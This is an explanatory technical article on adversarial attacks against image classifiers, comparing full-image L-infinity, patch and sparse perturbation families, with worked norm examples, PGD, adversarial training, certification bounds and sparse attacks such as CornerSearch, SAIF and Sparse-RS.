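# Patch and sparse adversarial attacks within fixed L-infinity budgets

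## Adversarial examples, threat models and norms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding that barely visible changes could make such networks mislabel pictures they had classified correctly.

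A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, called coordinates. A greyscale image of h × w pixels has h × w coordinates, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each coordinate in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255, so coordinates run from 0 to 1 and one stored step becomes 1/255, about 0.004. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and 3,072 coordinates. Images from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually enter the network at 224 × 224, with 50,176 pixels and 150,528 coordinates.

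The original list is x, its correct label is y, and the list of changes, called the perturbation, is δ. The classifier computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier outputs a class other than y, every coordinate of x + δ lies between 0 and 1, and δ belongs to the set of changes the attacker may make.

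Random changes rarely do this, evidently because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the model they were made for.

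In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained how many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n coordinates by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight. With ε = 4/255 and m = 0.01, the sum changes by about 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 24 for an ImageNet image, although no coordinate moves by more than four pixel-value levels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

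### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one nobody can test the claim that a model is robust. An attacker with no limits on these changes could paint a different object over the picture.

The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder because only one class counts as success. Sometimes one kind of error matters much more than another. Operators of malware detectors, for example, worry mainly about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

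A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and any built-in defence, and can therefore calculate how the output responds to each coordinate. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) studies a black-box attacker who submits images and reads the score for every class. A more restricted attacker sees only the predicted label. Another may train or borrow a similar model, attack that one, and hope that the perturbation transfers to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed such transfer between networks trained on entirely separate data. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists intermediate "grey-box" access and a "no-box" attacker with neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it.

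Most evaluations assume white-box access, even though few real attackers would have it. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box method, so robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

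The set of permitted changes is called the perturbation family, written Δ in the formulas below. Researchers generally choose Δ so that a person would give x and x + δ the same label. Δ may limit how far each coordinate moves, how many pixels change, where those pixels lie, or some combination of these. Results hold only for the family they were obtained with. If a defence is claimed to withstand one type of change, Carlini and colleagues do not count a successful attack of another type as a break of that defence, though the finding may still be useful. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise points out that attack success rates cannot be directly compared across threat models.

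### Four ways to measure a change

Most perturbation families rest on a norm, a rule that turns the list δ into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a list of n changes:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the total absolute change, and setting it to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the result approaches the largest single change, which is the L-infinity norm. L0 counts the nonzero entries. Strictly speaking, it is not a norm, and the formula cannot produce it because setting p to 0 would require dividing by zero.

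A grey image has four pixels with stored values 51, 128, 179 and 254. An attacker raises the first pixel by three steps and lowers the third by four, so δ = (3/255, 0, −4/255, 0).

| Measure | What it records | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many entries change | first and third | 2 |
| L1 | total change | 3/255 + 4/255 | 7/255 ≈ 0.027 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | √(3² + 4²) / 255 | 5/255 ≈ 0.020 |
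| L-infinity | largest single change | the larger of 3/255 and 4/255 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

If the attacker instead moves all four pixels by 4/255, L-infinity stays the same, while L0 rises to 4 and L1 to 16/255. If the attacker only turns one black pixel white, L0 drops to 1 and the other three measures rise to 1. Limiting one measure can therefore leave another almost unconstrained, and much of the difference between attack types comes from this.

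On colour images, L0 can count either changed pixels or changed coordinates, the individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, build the same rule into their formula, and Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adopt it because they consider it more meaningful for images. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count coordinates, so their attack treats a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 inputs.

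A limit of 50 pixels allows up to three times as many changes as a limit of 50 coordinates, because 50 pixels contain 150 coordinates. In the *Sparse-RS* experiments, Croce and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model that had some training against L1 perturbations. Their attack raised the model's error to 81.0% when it could change 24 pixels and to 38.3% when it could change 24 coordinates. They call the two limits different threat models that are "not directly comparable". From here on, k is a number of pixels.

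### Projected gradient descent

To find a harmful δ, an attacker needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, usually the loss L(θ, x, y) that training minimises. The loss is low when the model, with weights θ, favours the correct label y and high when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image x gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each coordinate would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses this gradient in a single step, moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

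Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces that single large step with many smaller ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. For an L-infinity budget, it works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each coordinate by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Project the result back into the allowed set: pull any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest valid value.
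3. Repeat from the new image, for a fixed number of rounds or until the label changes.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and x′ for the current image:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

The four-pixel image shows the projection at work. Let ε be 4/255 and α be 3/255, and suppose the gradient favours raising pixels one, two and four and lowering pixel three. The first step would change the stored values by +3, +3, −3 and +3. The last pixel began at 254, however, and can rise only to 255, so its change shrinks to +1. A second step in the same directions would take the first three changes to six steps each, and projection cuts them back to four. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss; it descends on the negative of it.)

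PGD can stop at a point where every small move lowers the loss, even though another image within the budget has a higher loss. Attackers therefore often run it several times from random points inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would do little better. This evidence was encouraging, but it came from particular networks on two small image collections, and later work found models on which plain PGD fails badly.

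### Adversarial training

The same machinery yields a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that Δ permits. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of the average, across images (x, y), of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

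In practice, training alternates between the attacker's inner maximization and the defender's outer minimization. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for damaging perturbations against the current weights, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to do better on the perturbed images.

Training on random noise protects a network against adversarial examples far less than adversarial training with perturbations of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with their one-step attack, and it misclassified 89.4% of the images. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, while training with a random shift of plus or minus ε at every pixel reduced it only to 86.2%. Random shifts mostly cancel each other out, so they rarely produce a difficult training example.

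Adversarial training takes a lot of compute on larger images, since every attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used just two attack steps per update at a budget of 4/255. After 300 epochs, one of the paper's smaller models correctly labelled 72.7% of unaltered images and 49.5% of attacked ones.

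If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change can fool the model on that image. PGD finds a high loss, but it doesn't guarantee that this loss is the highest.

### Why attacks and proofs bound robustness from opposite sides

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy strictly, as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in Δ. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers normally report the share still classified correctly after a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every error the attack finds is real, but a weak attack may miss others.

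A certificate is a proof that no change in a stated family alters the model's prediction for a given image. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes randomized smoothing among the main defences. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image and outputs the label predicted most often. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a sufficiently small change to the image cannot alter the result. The margin is estimated from a finite sample, so the proof has a small, chosen probability of error. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the method of proof may be too crude to show it. If 60 of 100 test images survive an attack and 35 correctly classified ones have certificates,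 true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%.

Upper bounds can be very loose. Defensive distillation, a training scheme from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded on every image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explained one way PGD fails. A very confident model can have a gradient so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one such CIFAR-10 model, dividing all the class scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack far more effective.

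AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The attacks are two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a search for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. For all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported.

Even on models without such obvious faults, the choice of attack can reverse a ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. One convolutional network beat a small transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but lost by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The 0.7-point gap under AutoAttack is too small to settle which model is better on so few images, but the reversal shows that the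 PGD result did not prove the convolutional network was better.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack at fixed budgets, including L-infinity limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on that CIFAR-10 list and 30 on the ImageNet one. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop at prediction time, which often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

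## How patch, sparse and full-image perturbations differ

The L-infinity limits on RobustBench let an attacker change every coordinate of an image, but only by a small amount. Many other attacks leave most of the image unchanged and alter either a few scattered pixels or a single region, with or without a limit ε on each coordinate. This gives five perturbation families, and a guarantee against one may also hold against another without the reverse being true.

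### The five sets

Let x be a colour image with d pixels, so the perturbation δ has 3d entries. All five families require valid colours, meaning every coordinate of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. "Capped" means the limit ε also applies. "Uncapped" means the changed pixels may take any valid colour.

| Family | Condition on δ, besides valid colours |
|---|---|
| Full-image | no coordinate changes by more than ε |
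| Uncapped sparse | at most k pixels change |
| Capped sparse | at most k pixels change, and no coordinate changes by more than ε |
| Uncapped patch | all changed pixels lie in one region from a list of allowed regions |
| Capped patch | all changed pixels lie in one allowed region, and no coordinate changes by more than ε |

The list of regions specifies where the attacker may place the patch. If a 50 × 50 square may go anywhere, the list contains every such square that fits in the image, whereas a fixed position leaves only one region in the list.

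Croce and Hein write the capped sparse family as the intersection of three sets: changes to at most k pixels, changes of at most ε per coordinate, and changes that keep colours valid. The last two conditions together restrict each coordinate of the changed image to the interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) writes the same kind of change as the entrywise product of a perturbation of at most ε and a mask that selects at most k coordinates, rather than k pixels.

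Patches have two common notations. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, add a perturbation δ that is zero outside a rectangle. *CertMask* (2025) describes replacement instead:

x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

Here r is a mask with 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, z is the attacker's picture, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Setting δ = r ⊙ (z − x) turns the replacement notation into the additive one. The replacement notation suits a sticker, which hides what is beneath it. The additive notation is more convenient for capped patches because the cap limits z − x, so the permitted z depends on the picture underneath.

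"Patch attack" usually means an attack with no limit on how much each pixel in the patch can change. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) explored what attackers could do if their changes no longer had to be imperceptible. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes this step as discarding the constraint on the patch's magnitude, and *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) still defines a patch attack as one with "no bound on pixel magnitude". One exception is *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), which limits how strongly the attacker may change each region. The meaning of ε also varies. In *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), it is the number of pixels an attacker may change, so ε = 5 means that five pixels can be changed to any colour.

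### Why every capped change fits inside the full-image set

Every capped patch change δ also belongs to the full-image family with the same ε. The cap limits each coordinate's change to at most ε inside the attacker's chosen region R, and every change outside R is zero. The perturbed image x + δ has valid colours by assumption. The same proof works for capped sparse changes, with the k chosen pixels in place of R.

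The argument never uses the position, size or shape of R. A 50 × 50 square fits into a 224 × 224 image at 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions. An attacker may try them all and keep the most harmful, and every attempt still lies in the full-image set. If no allowed region has more than k pixels, the families nest as follows:

capped patch ⊆ capped sparse ⊆ full-image

uncapped patch ⊆ uncapped sparse

A model that keeps its label under every full-image change of size ε therefore keeps it under every capped patch and every capped sparse change of that size. This holds for any model, linear or not, because the proof concerns only the changes. So true robust accuracy against capped patches cannot be lower than true robust accuracy against the full-image family. Measured scores are only upper bounds on these accuracies, so they may not follow the same order.

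*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel independently, so an attacker who leaves some pixels unchanged cannot change others by more in return. An L2 limit allows this trade because it bounds the total size of the perturbation. For example, moving every coordinate of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1. Under the same L2 limit, an attacker who changed only a 50 × 50 square could move each coordinate there by about 18/255.

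Nakagawa and colleagues prove a similar containment for a related family of perturbations. They divide the image into fixed, non-overlapping groups of pixels and let the attacker change k groups, each by at most ε in L2 distance. These perturbations all belong to a larger set in which every group may change by up to ε, so a proof for the larger set holds whichever k groups the attacker picks.

But such a proof can be very loose. In tests on digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, with ε = 0.1 and k = 1, the larger set raised the computed worst-case score gap by 93% on average. A tighter enclosing set, which limits the sum of the groups' L2 changes to kε, raised it by only 0.34%. On full-size digits and a small adversarially trained network, the larger set certified 70 of 100 images and the tighter set certified 91. When k rose from 1 to 10, the larger set still certified 70 because it ignores k, while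 the tighter set certified 80. Containment can therefore prove a model safe against weak localised changes, but a failed proof over the larger set does not show that the model is unsafe.

For any ε below 0.5, the full-image set no longer contains every sparse or patch change once the cap is removed. Every coordinate lies at least 0.5 from one end of its range, so an attacker who can recolour even one pixel can move a coordinate by more than ε. The uncapped sets don't contain every full-image change either, because a full-image attacker can alter more pixels than a sparse or patch attacker. The changes that belong to both an uncapped set and the full-image set are exactly those in the corresponding capped set.

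### The largest change to a linear score

A linear model shows how much the attacker loses or gains by moving from one family to another. Suppose the model computes the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b from n coordinates and chooses between two labels by its sign. A perturbation changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. For the full-image family:

|Σ wᵢδᵢ| ≤ Σ |wᵢ| |δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ|

The attacker reaches this bound with the sign-following shift that Goodfellow and colleagues described, or reverses the shift to lower the score. The bound is exact when every coordinate starts at least ε away from both 0 and 1. Otherwise, some coordinates can reach 0 or 1 before moving by the full ε, so the true maximum may be slightly smaller.

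For a capped patch in region R, every term outside R is zero:

largest change = ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over the coordinates in R)

A patch attacker who can choose the location picks the region with the largest sum of |wᵢ|. A capped sparse attacker adds up |wᵢ| over the three colour channels of each pixel and picks the k pixels with the highest totals. For the same number of pixels, the sparse attack is at least as damaging as the patch, because the sparse attacker could choose the same pixels as the patch.

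Dividing the patch result by the full-image result cancels ε, so a capped patch can achieve a share of the full-image effect equal to R's share of the total absolute weight. With equal weights, that is R's share of the area. If a model put 60% of its absolute weight on one small corner, even a capped patch confined to that corner could achieve 60% of the full-image effect.

Without a cap, the valid range limits how far each coordinate can change, instead of ε. A coordinate with value xᵢ can rise by 1 − xᵢ or fall by xᵢ, so it contributes |wᵢ| times the distance available in the harmful direction, which is at most |wᵢ|. Deng and colleagues use this rule to compute the exact maximum of a linear function over the uncapped sparse family. They find the most each pixel can contribute within its valid range and add up the largest contributions.

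The formulas hold exactly in the first layer of a deep network, before any nonlinearity, because each unit there computes a linear function of the image. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, build proofs from this starting point. For one patch position, they give each coordinate inside the patch the interval from 0 to 1 and each coordinate outside it a single fixed value. They then calculate, layer by layer, which outputs these intervals allow. In the full-image case, every coordinate instead starts with a short interval around its original value.

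### A worked example at 4/255

On a 224 × 224 colour image, a 50 × 50 patch covers 7,500 coordinates, about 5% of the total. The table gives the largest possible L1 and L2 sizes for ε = 4/255. The uncapped figures assume that every changed coordinate can change by the full range, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

| Perturbation | Coordinates | Largest L1 | Largest L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image | 150,528 | 2,361 | 6.1 |
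| Capped 50 × 50 patch | 7,500 | 118 | 1.36 |
| Uncapped 50 × 50 patch | 7,500 | 7,500 | 86.6 |
| One uncapped pixel | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |

If all weights have the same absolute value, the largest score change is that value times the L1 figure. With weights of 0.01, the capped patch can shift the score by 1.2, the full-image attack by about 24, and the uncapped patch by 75. Removing the cap lets the same patch shift the score up to 64 times as far.

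An uncapped patch that covers a fraction f of the image can change the score by up to 0.01 × f × n, compared with 0.01 × ε × n for the full-image attack. The two are equal when f = ε. At ε = 4/255, the patch must cover 1.6% of the image, or about 787 pixels, to match the full-image attack, so a 28 × 28 patch is slightly weaker and a 29 × 29 patch is stronger. On a mid-grey image, each coordinate can move by only 0.5, so the patch needs twice the area, roughly 40 × 40 pixels.

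The containment result does not work in reverse, so robustness to capped patches does not imply robustness to full-image changes. With the numbers above, if the correct label leads by 10 points, no capped 50 × 50 patch can overturn that lead, wherever the attacker puts it, but a full-image change with the same ε can. If the lead is 30 points, the full-image attack fails too, but an uncapped patch may still succeed, so robustness to full-image changes does not imply robustness to uncapped patches.

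Guarantees stated in L2 also cover much larger capped patches than uncapped ones. Suppose a proof covers every change with an L2 size of up to 2. At ε = 4/255, a capped patch of s × s pixels has an L2 size of at most ε × s × √3, which is 1.98 for s = 73 and 2.01 for s = 74. The proof therefore covers every capped patch up to 73 × 73, in any position, which is more than a tenth of the image. It covers only one uncapped pixel, because changing one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1.73 and changing two has an L2 size of 2.45. It does not cover the whole full-image family at 4/255, whose changes have L2 sizes of up to 6.1.

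The cap also strongly affects attacks on real networks. Arvinte and colleagues used PGD to attack an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, changing only pixels inside small, randomly placed rectangles. The attack succeeded 15.9% of the time at ε = 8/255, 25.6% at 16/255, 62.8% at 64/255 and 82.2% with no cap. Some of the 15.9% may be ordinary error, because the classifier mislabelled about 10% of unaltered test images and the researchers chose which images to attack at random.

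### Borderline cases

Papers often describe the patch's location as unknown, which normally means that the attacker chooses it and the defender doesn't know it. *CertMask* assumes a known patch size but allows any position and content, which gives a definite list of regions. *Concept-Based Masking* assumes only that the patch is much smaller than the image, without fixing its size. A proof would need an upper limit on the size, because without one there is no definite set of changes to check.

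The set of uncapped patch perturbations at one position is simple because each coordinate is either free or fixed. If the patch can go anywhere, the set becomes a union of thousands of such sets, and Chiang and colleagues certify an image by checking each position in turn. Capped patches do not strictly require checking each position, because a proof for full-image perturbations under the same cap covers all positions at once.

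A randomly placed patch is a weaker threat than one whose position the attacker chooses. Arvinte and colleagues tested uncapped patches on a classifier protected by a detector, with an attacker who knew both. The success rate averaged 32% across positions, but rose to 88% when they counted an image as broken if any of 40 positions worked.

A universal patch is a single picture that must fool the model on many images. Brown and colleagues printed such a patch as a sticker and placed it on a table, and a classifier labelled a photograph of the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The attacker must choose z before seeing the image, but the result on each image is still an uncapped patch change. A model that withstands every image-specific patch of a given size and position therefore also withstands every universal patch of that size and position.

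A universal patch that replaces pixels usually can't stay within an L-infinity budget of ε. If one value z is within ε of the same coordinate in two images, those images differ there by at most 2ε, and photographs usually differ by much more. A universal attack with this budget therefore has to add the same δ to every image instead of pasting in the same z.

The universal patch in *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) fits the definitions less neatly. Its mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the attacker's picture may be partly transparent. The method penalises large masks but sets no maximum size, so the mask could in principle cover the whole image. Where the mask has the value m, no coordinate can change by more than m. A mask that covered the whole image with no value above 4/255 would therefore produce a full-image perturbation within the usual budget.

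An adversarial frame can either surround an image or cover its edges. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018) adds a thin border around the image and leaves its content unchanged. This makes the image larger, so subtracting the original from it requires specifying what the border replaces. Croce and colleagues avoid this problem by overwriting the outermost pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, a frame two pixels wide then contains 224² − 220² = 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the image.

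Such a frame is one connected region in a fixed position, so it counts as a patch, though not a rectangular one. Its shape matters for proofs. As Chiang and colleagues note, a guarantee against square patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square, but the only square that contains a frame is the whole image. The frame also belongs to the uncapped sparse family with k = 1,776, and a capped frame belongs to the full-image family. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) describes a border attack on video that runs L-infinity PGD only on the edge of each still.

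"Patch" has another meaning in vision transformers, a widely used type of image model. They cut the image into a grid of squares and process each square as one unit, called a token or a patch. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacks a single token, which for one of the models tested is 1/196 of the image, or a 16 × 16 square at 224 × 224. The strength of the change is unlimited, so this is an uncapped patch attack with 196 allowed regions, whereas a freely placed square of that size would have 43,681. The paper also tests a "mild" version with an L-infinity or L2 cap and a "sparse" version that changes only some of the values inside the token. In some experiments the attacker may change up to four tokens, which need not touch, so the combined change belongs to the sparse family.

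The perturbation family affected which model looked more robust. Against full-image PGD with ε = 0.001, the robust accuracy of DeiT-S, a transformer, was 18.7 percentage points higher than that of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Against the uncapped single-token attack, DeiT-S's robust accuracy was 16.3 points lower. Fu and colleagues tailored this attack to transformers and used a different method to choose the region for ResNet-50, so the comparison depends on the attack algorithms as well as the perturbation sets.

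Sometimes "patch" describes only how the noise looks. *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a budget ε of 16/255. When a step pushes a coordinate past the budget, the algorithm passes part of the excess to neighbouring pixels and then clips the result. The noise forms visible clumps, but it may cover the whole image and its only size limit is ε, so this is a full-image attack. The method in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing* is also a full-image attack because, although it updates one region after another, the finished perturbation has no limit except ε.

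*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) restricts the final perturbation by multiplying the noise by a fixed mask before adding it to the image, so pixels outside the mask keep their original values. With such a mask, a single fast-gradient step of size ε changes each pixel by at most ε. The result is a patch if the mask marks one connected region and a sparse perturbation if it marks several.

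## Sparse attacks, with and without a limit per pixel

For a linear score, an attacker can find the k most damaging pixels by sorting them by their individual effects. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others change too. Two pixels that barely matter on their own may flip the label together, and the two most harmful single pixels may do little more together than either does alone. To be sure of finding the best k pixels, the attacker would have to compare whole sets, and a 224 × 224 image contains about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels and more than 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 50. A cap on each coordinate does not reduce these numbers, because it only limits how much the chosen pixels can change.

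Sparse changes are also harder to search with gradient methods because they do not form a convex set. Full-image changes of at most ε do form one, since the average of any two is also at most ε, so an attack can move gradually from one to the other. With k = 1, however, the average of a change to pixel A and a change to pixel B alters two pixels, which breaks the limit. When PGD takes a small step towards a promising new pixel, the projection usually resets that pixel before its change can grow. Zhong and Liu note that the resulting updates often differ greatly from the gradient's direction.

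### Ranking pixels one at a time

An early sparse attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of 2016, ranks pixels by their gradients and searches among the top-ranked ones for a set that produces a chosen label. It sets no limit on how much each pixel can change. When Croce and Hein ran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, it succeeded on every image but changed a median of 47 pixels.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai's one-pixel attack, also uncapped, changes a single pixel and uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. With k = 1, there are no combinations of pixels to choose between. If the attacker tries only the eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each set to 0 or 1, a CIFAR-10 image has 8,192 possible one-pixel changes, and a computer can test them all.

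CornerSearch, one of the attacks in Croce and Hein's 2019 paper, builds larger changes from this exhaustive list. It needs the model's scores but not its weights.

1. For every pixel, make eight copies of the image, each with that pixel set to a different extreme colour.
2. Run all the copies through the model and rank the changes by how much they favour a wrong class over the correct one.
3. Draw k changes at random from the top N, favouring those near the top, and apply them together. If none of many such draws changes the label, increase k and try again.

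With N = 100, the top-ranked change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the hundredth. Each draw is independent, so a bad choice doesn't affect later ones. On the classifier where JSMA needed 47 pixels, uncapped CornerSearch needed a median of two and succeeded on 99.6% of images. However, large images require many queries, with about 400,000 for the first step alone at 224 × 224. To limit the change per pixel, the attacker replaces the extreme colours with the eight colours reached by moving each of the pixel's channels up or down by ε.

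### Caps that follow the image

The same paper adapts PGD to sparse changes. After each gradient step, PGD₀ clips every coordinate to its permitted range, whether or not the change per pixel is capped. It then keeps the changes to the k pixels that bring the result closest to the image the gradient step produced, and resets the rest. This finds the nearest allowed image exactly, so the projection does not explain why the attack still gets stuck. With 100 pixels and no cap, PGD₀ fooled a ResNet-50 on 39.3% of images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, compared with 64.0% for CornerSearch.

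Croce and Hein also objected to using one cap for the whole image. A shift that disappears in grass can stand out against a clear sky, so a uniform cap has to be very small to stay hidden everywhere. They proposed a limit that depends on the surroundings of each pixel:

largest change to a colour value x = κ · σ · x

Here κ is a constant set by the attacker. To get σ, the method computes the standard deviation of the colour value and its two horizontal neighbours, does the same vertically, and takes the square root of the smaller result. In a flat area, σ is zero and the pixel cannot change. It is also zero along a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, where colours do not vary in one direction. The three channels share one multiplier, which mostly changes the pixel's brightness rather than its hue.

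With κ = 0.4, a value of 0.5 between neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6, both horizontally and vertically, can change by up to about 15/255. The attack is therefore capped, though in textured areas the cap can be well above 4/255 or 8/255. With 100 pixels and κ = 0.4, the gradient version cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 88.4% to 27.6%. Uncapped PGD₀ cut it to 7.0% with 10 pixels, so the cap weakened the attack substantially even with ten times as many pixels.

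### Optimising the locations and the changes together

SAIF, from Imtiaz and colleagues, avoids projection altogether. In its product of a mask s and a capped perturbation p, the mask's entries may take any value from 0 to 1 as long as they sum to at most k. This makes both sets convex, and the attack can use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both s and p.
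2. Find the most harmful allowed extremes according to those gradients. For p, this means a change of +ε or −ε at every coordinate. For s, it means a 1 at the k most promising coordinates and a 0 elsewhere.
3. Move s and p part of the way towards these extremes, and repeat with smaller steps.

The average of two points in a convex set is also in the set, so it never needs to be projected back. Under the relaxation, however, averaging two masks that select different coordinates gives a mask with more than k nonzero entries. Imtiaz and colleagues report their success rates for perturbations that change at most k coordinates.

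With a cap of 10/255 and k = 1,000 coordinates, or 0.37% of the coordinates in a 299 × 299 input, SAIF fooled the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 on 89.0% of images. GreedyFool, which adds coordinates greedily and then removes unnecessary ones, reached 40.5%, and the capped version of PGD₀ reached 11.2%. But when Zhong and Liu tested SAIF without a tight cap on CIFAR-10 models trained against other perturbations, they found it much weaker than their own attack.

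The homotopy attack in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) instead aims to change as few coordinates as possible, with a limit on the change to each pixel. It minimises the attacker's loss plus a penalty λ for every changed coordinate. When λ is large, the best choice is to change nothing. The attack finds a starting value near the point where the first changes become worthwhile, then lowers λ in stages. Each stage begins with the previous solution, which keeps the perturbation sparse as it grows. Within a stage, the algorithm takes gradient steps and resets any coordinate whose change is not worth the penalty.

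Two safeguards help keep the attack sparse. The attack limits how many coordinates it can add in each stage, because a slight drop in λ can otherwise add thousands at once. It also checks whether the average change is far below the cap and, if so, pushes the chosen coordinates further before adding many more. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, removing both safeguards raised the average number of changed coordinates from 2,889 to 16,343.

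With a cap of 0.05, or about 13/255, the untargeted homotopy attack fooled Inception-v3 on all 1,000 test images and changed 387 coordinates on average, compared with 1,128 for GreedyFool. The attack can keep adding coordinates until it succeeds, which makes the 100% success rate less surprising. It is slow, taking almost nine minutes per targeted ImageNet attack.

### Random search and relaxed masks

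Sparse-RS uses no gradients and has no limit per pixel. It starts with k random pixels, each set to a random extreme colour. In every round, it swaps some of them for new pixels with new random colours and keeps the result only if the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks. It swaps fewer pixels over time, so the search moves from large jumps to small refinements. Each candidate changes at most k pixels by construction, so the awkward shape of the set of sparse perturbations causes no problem.

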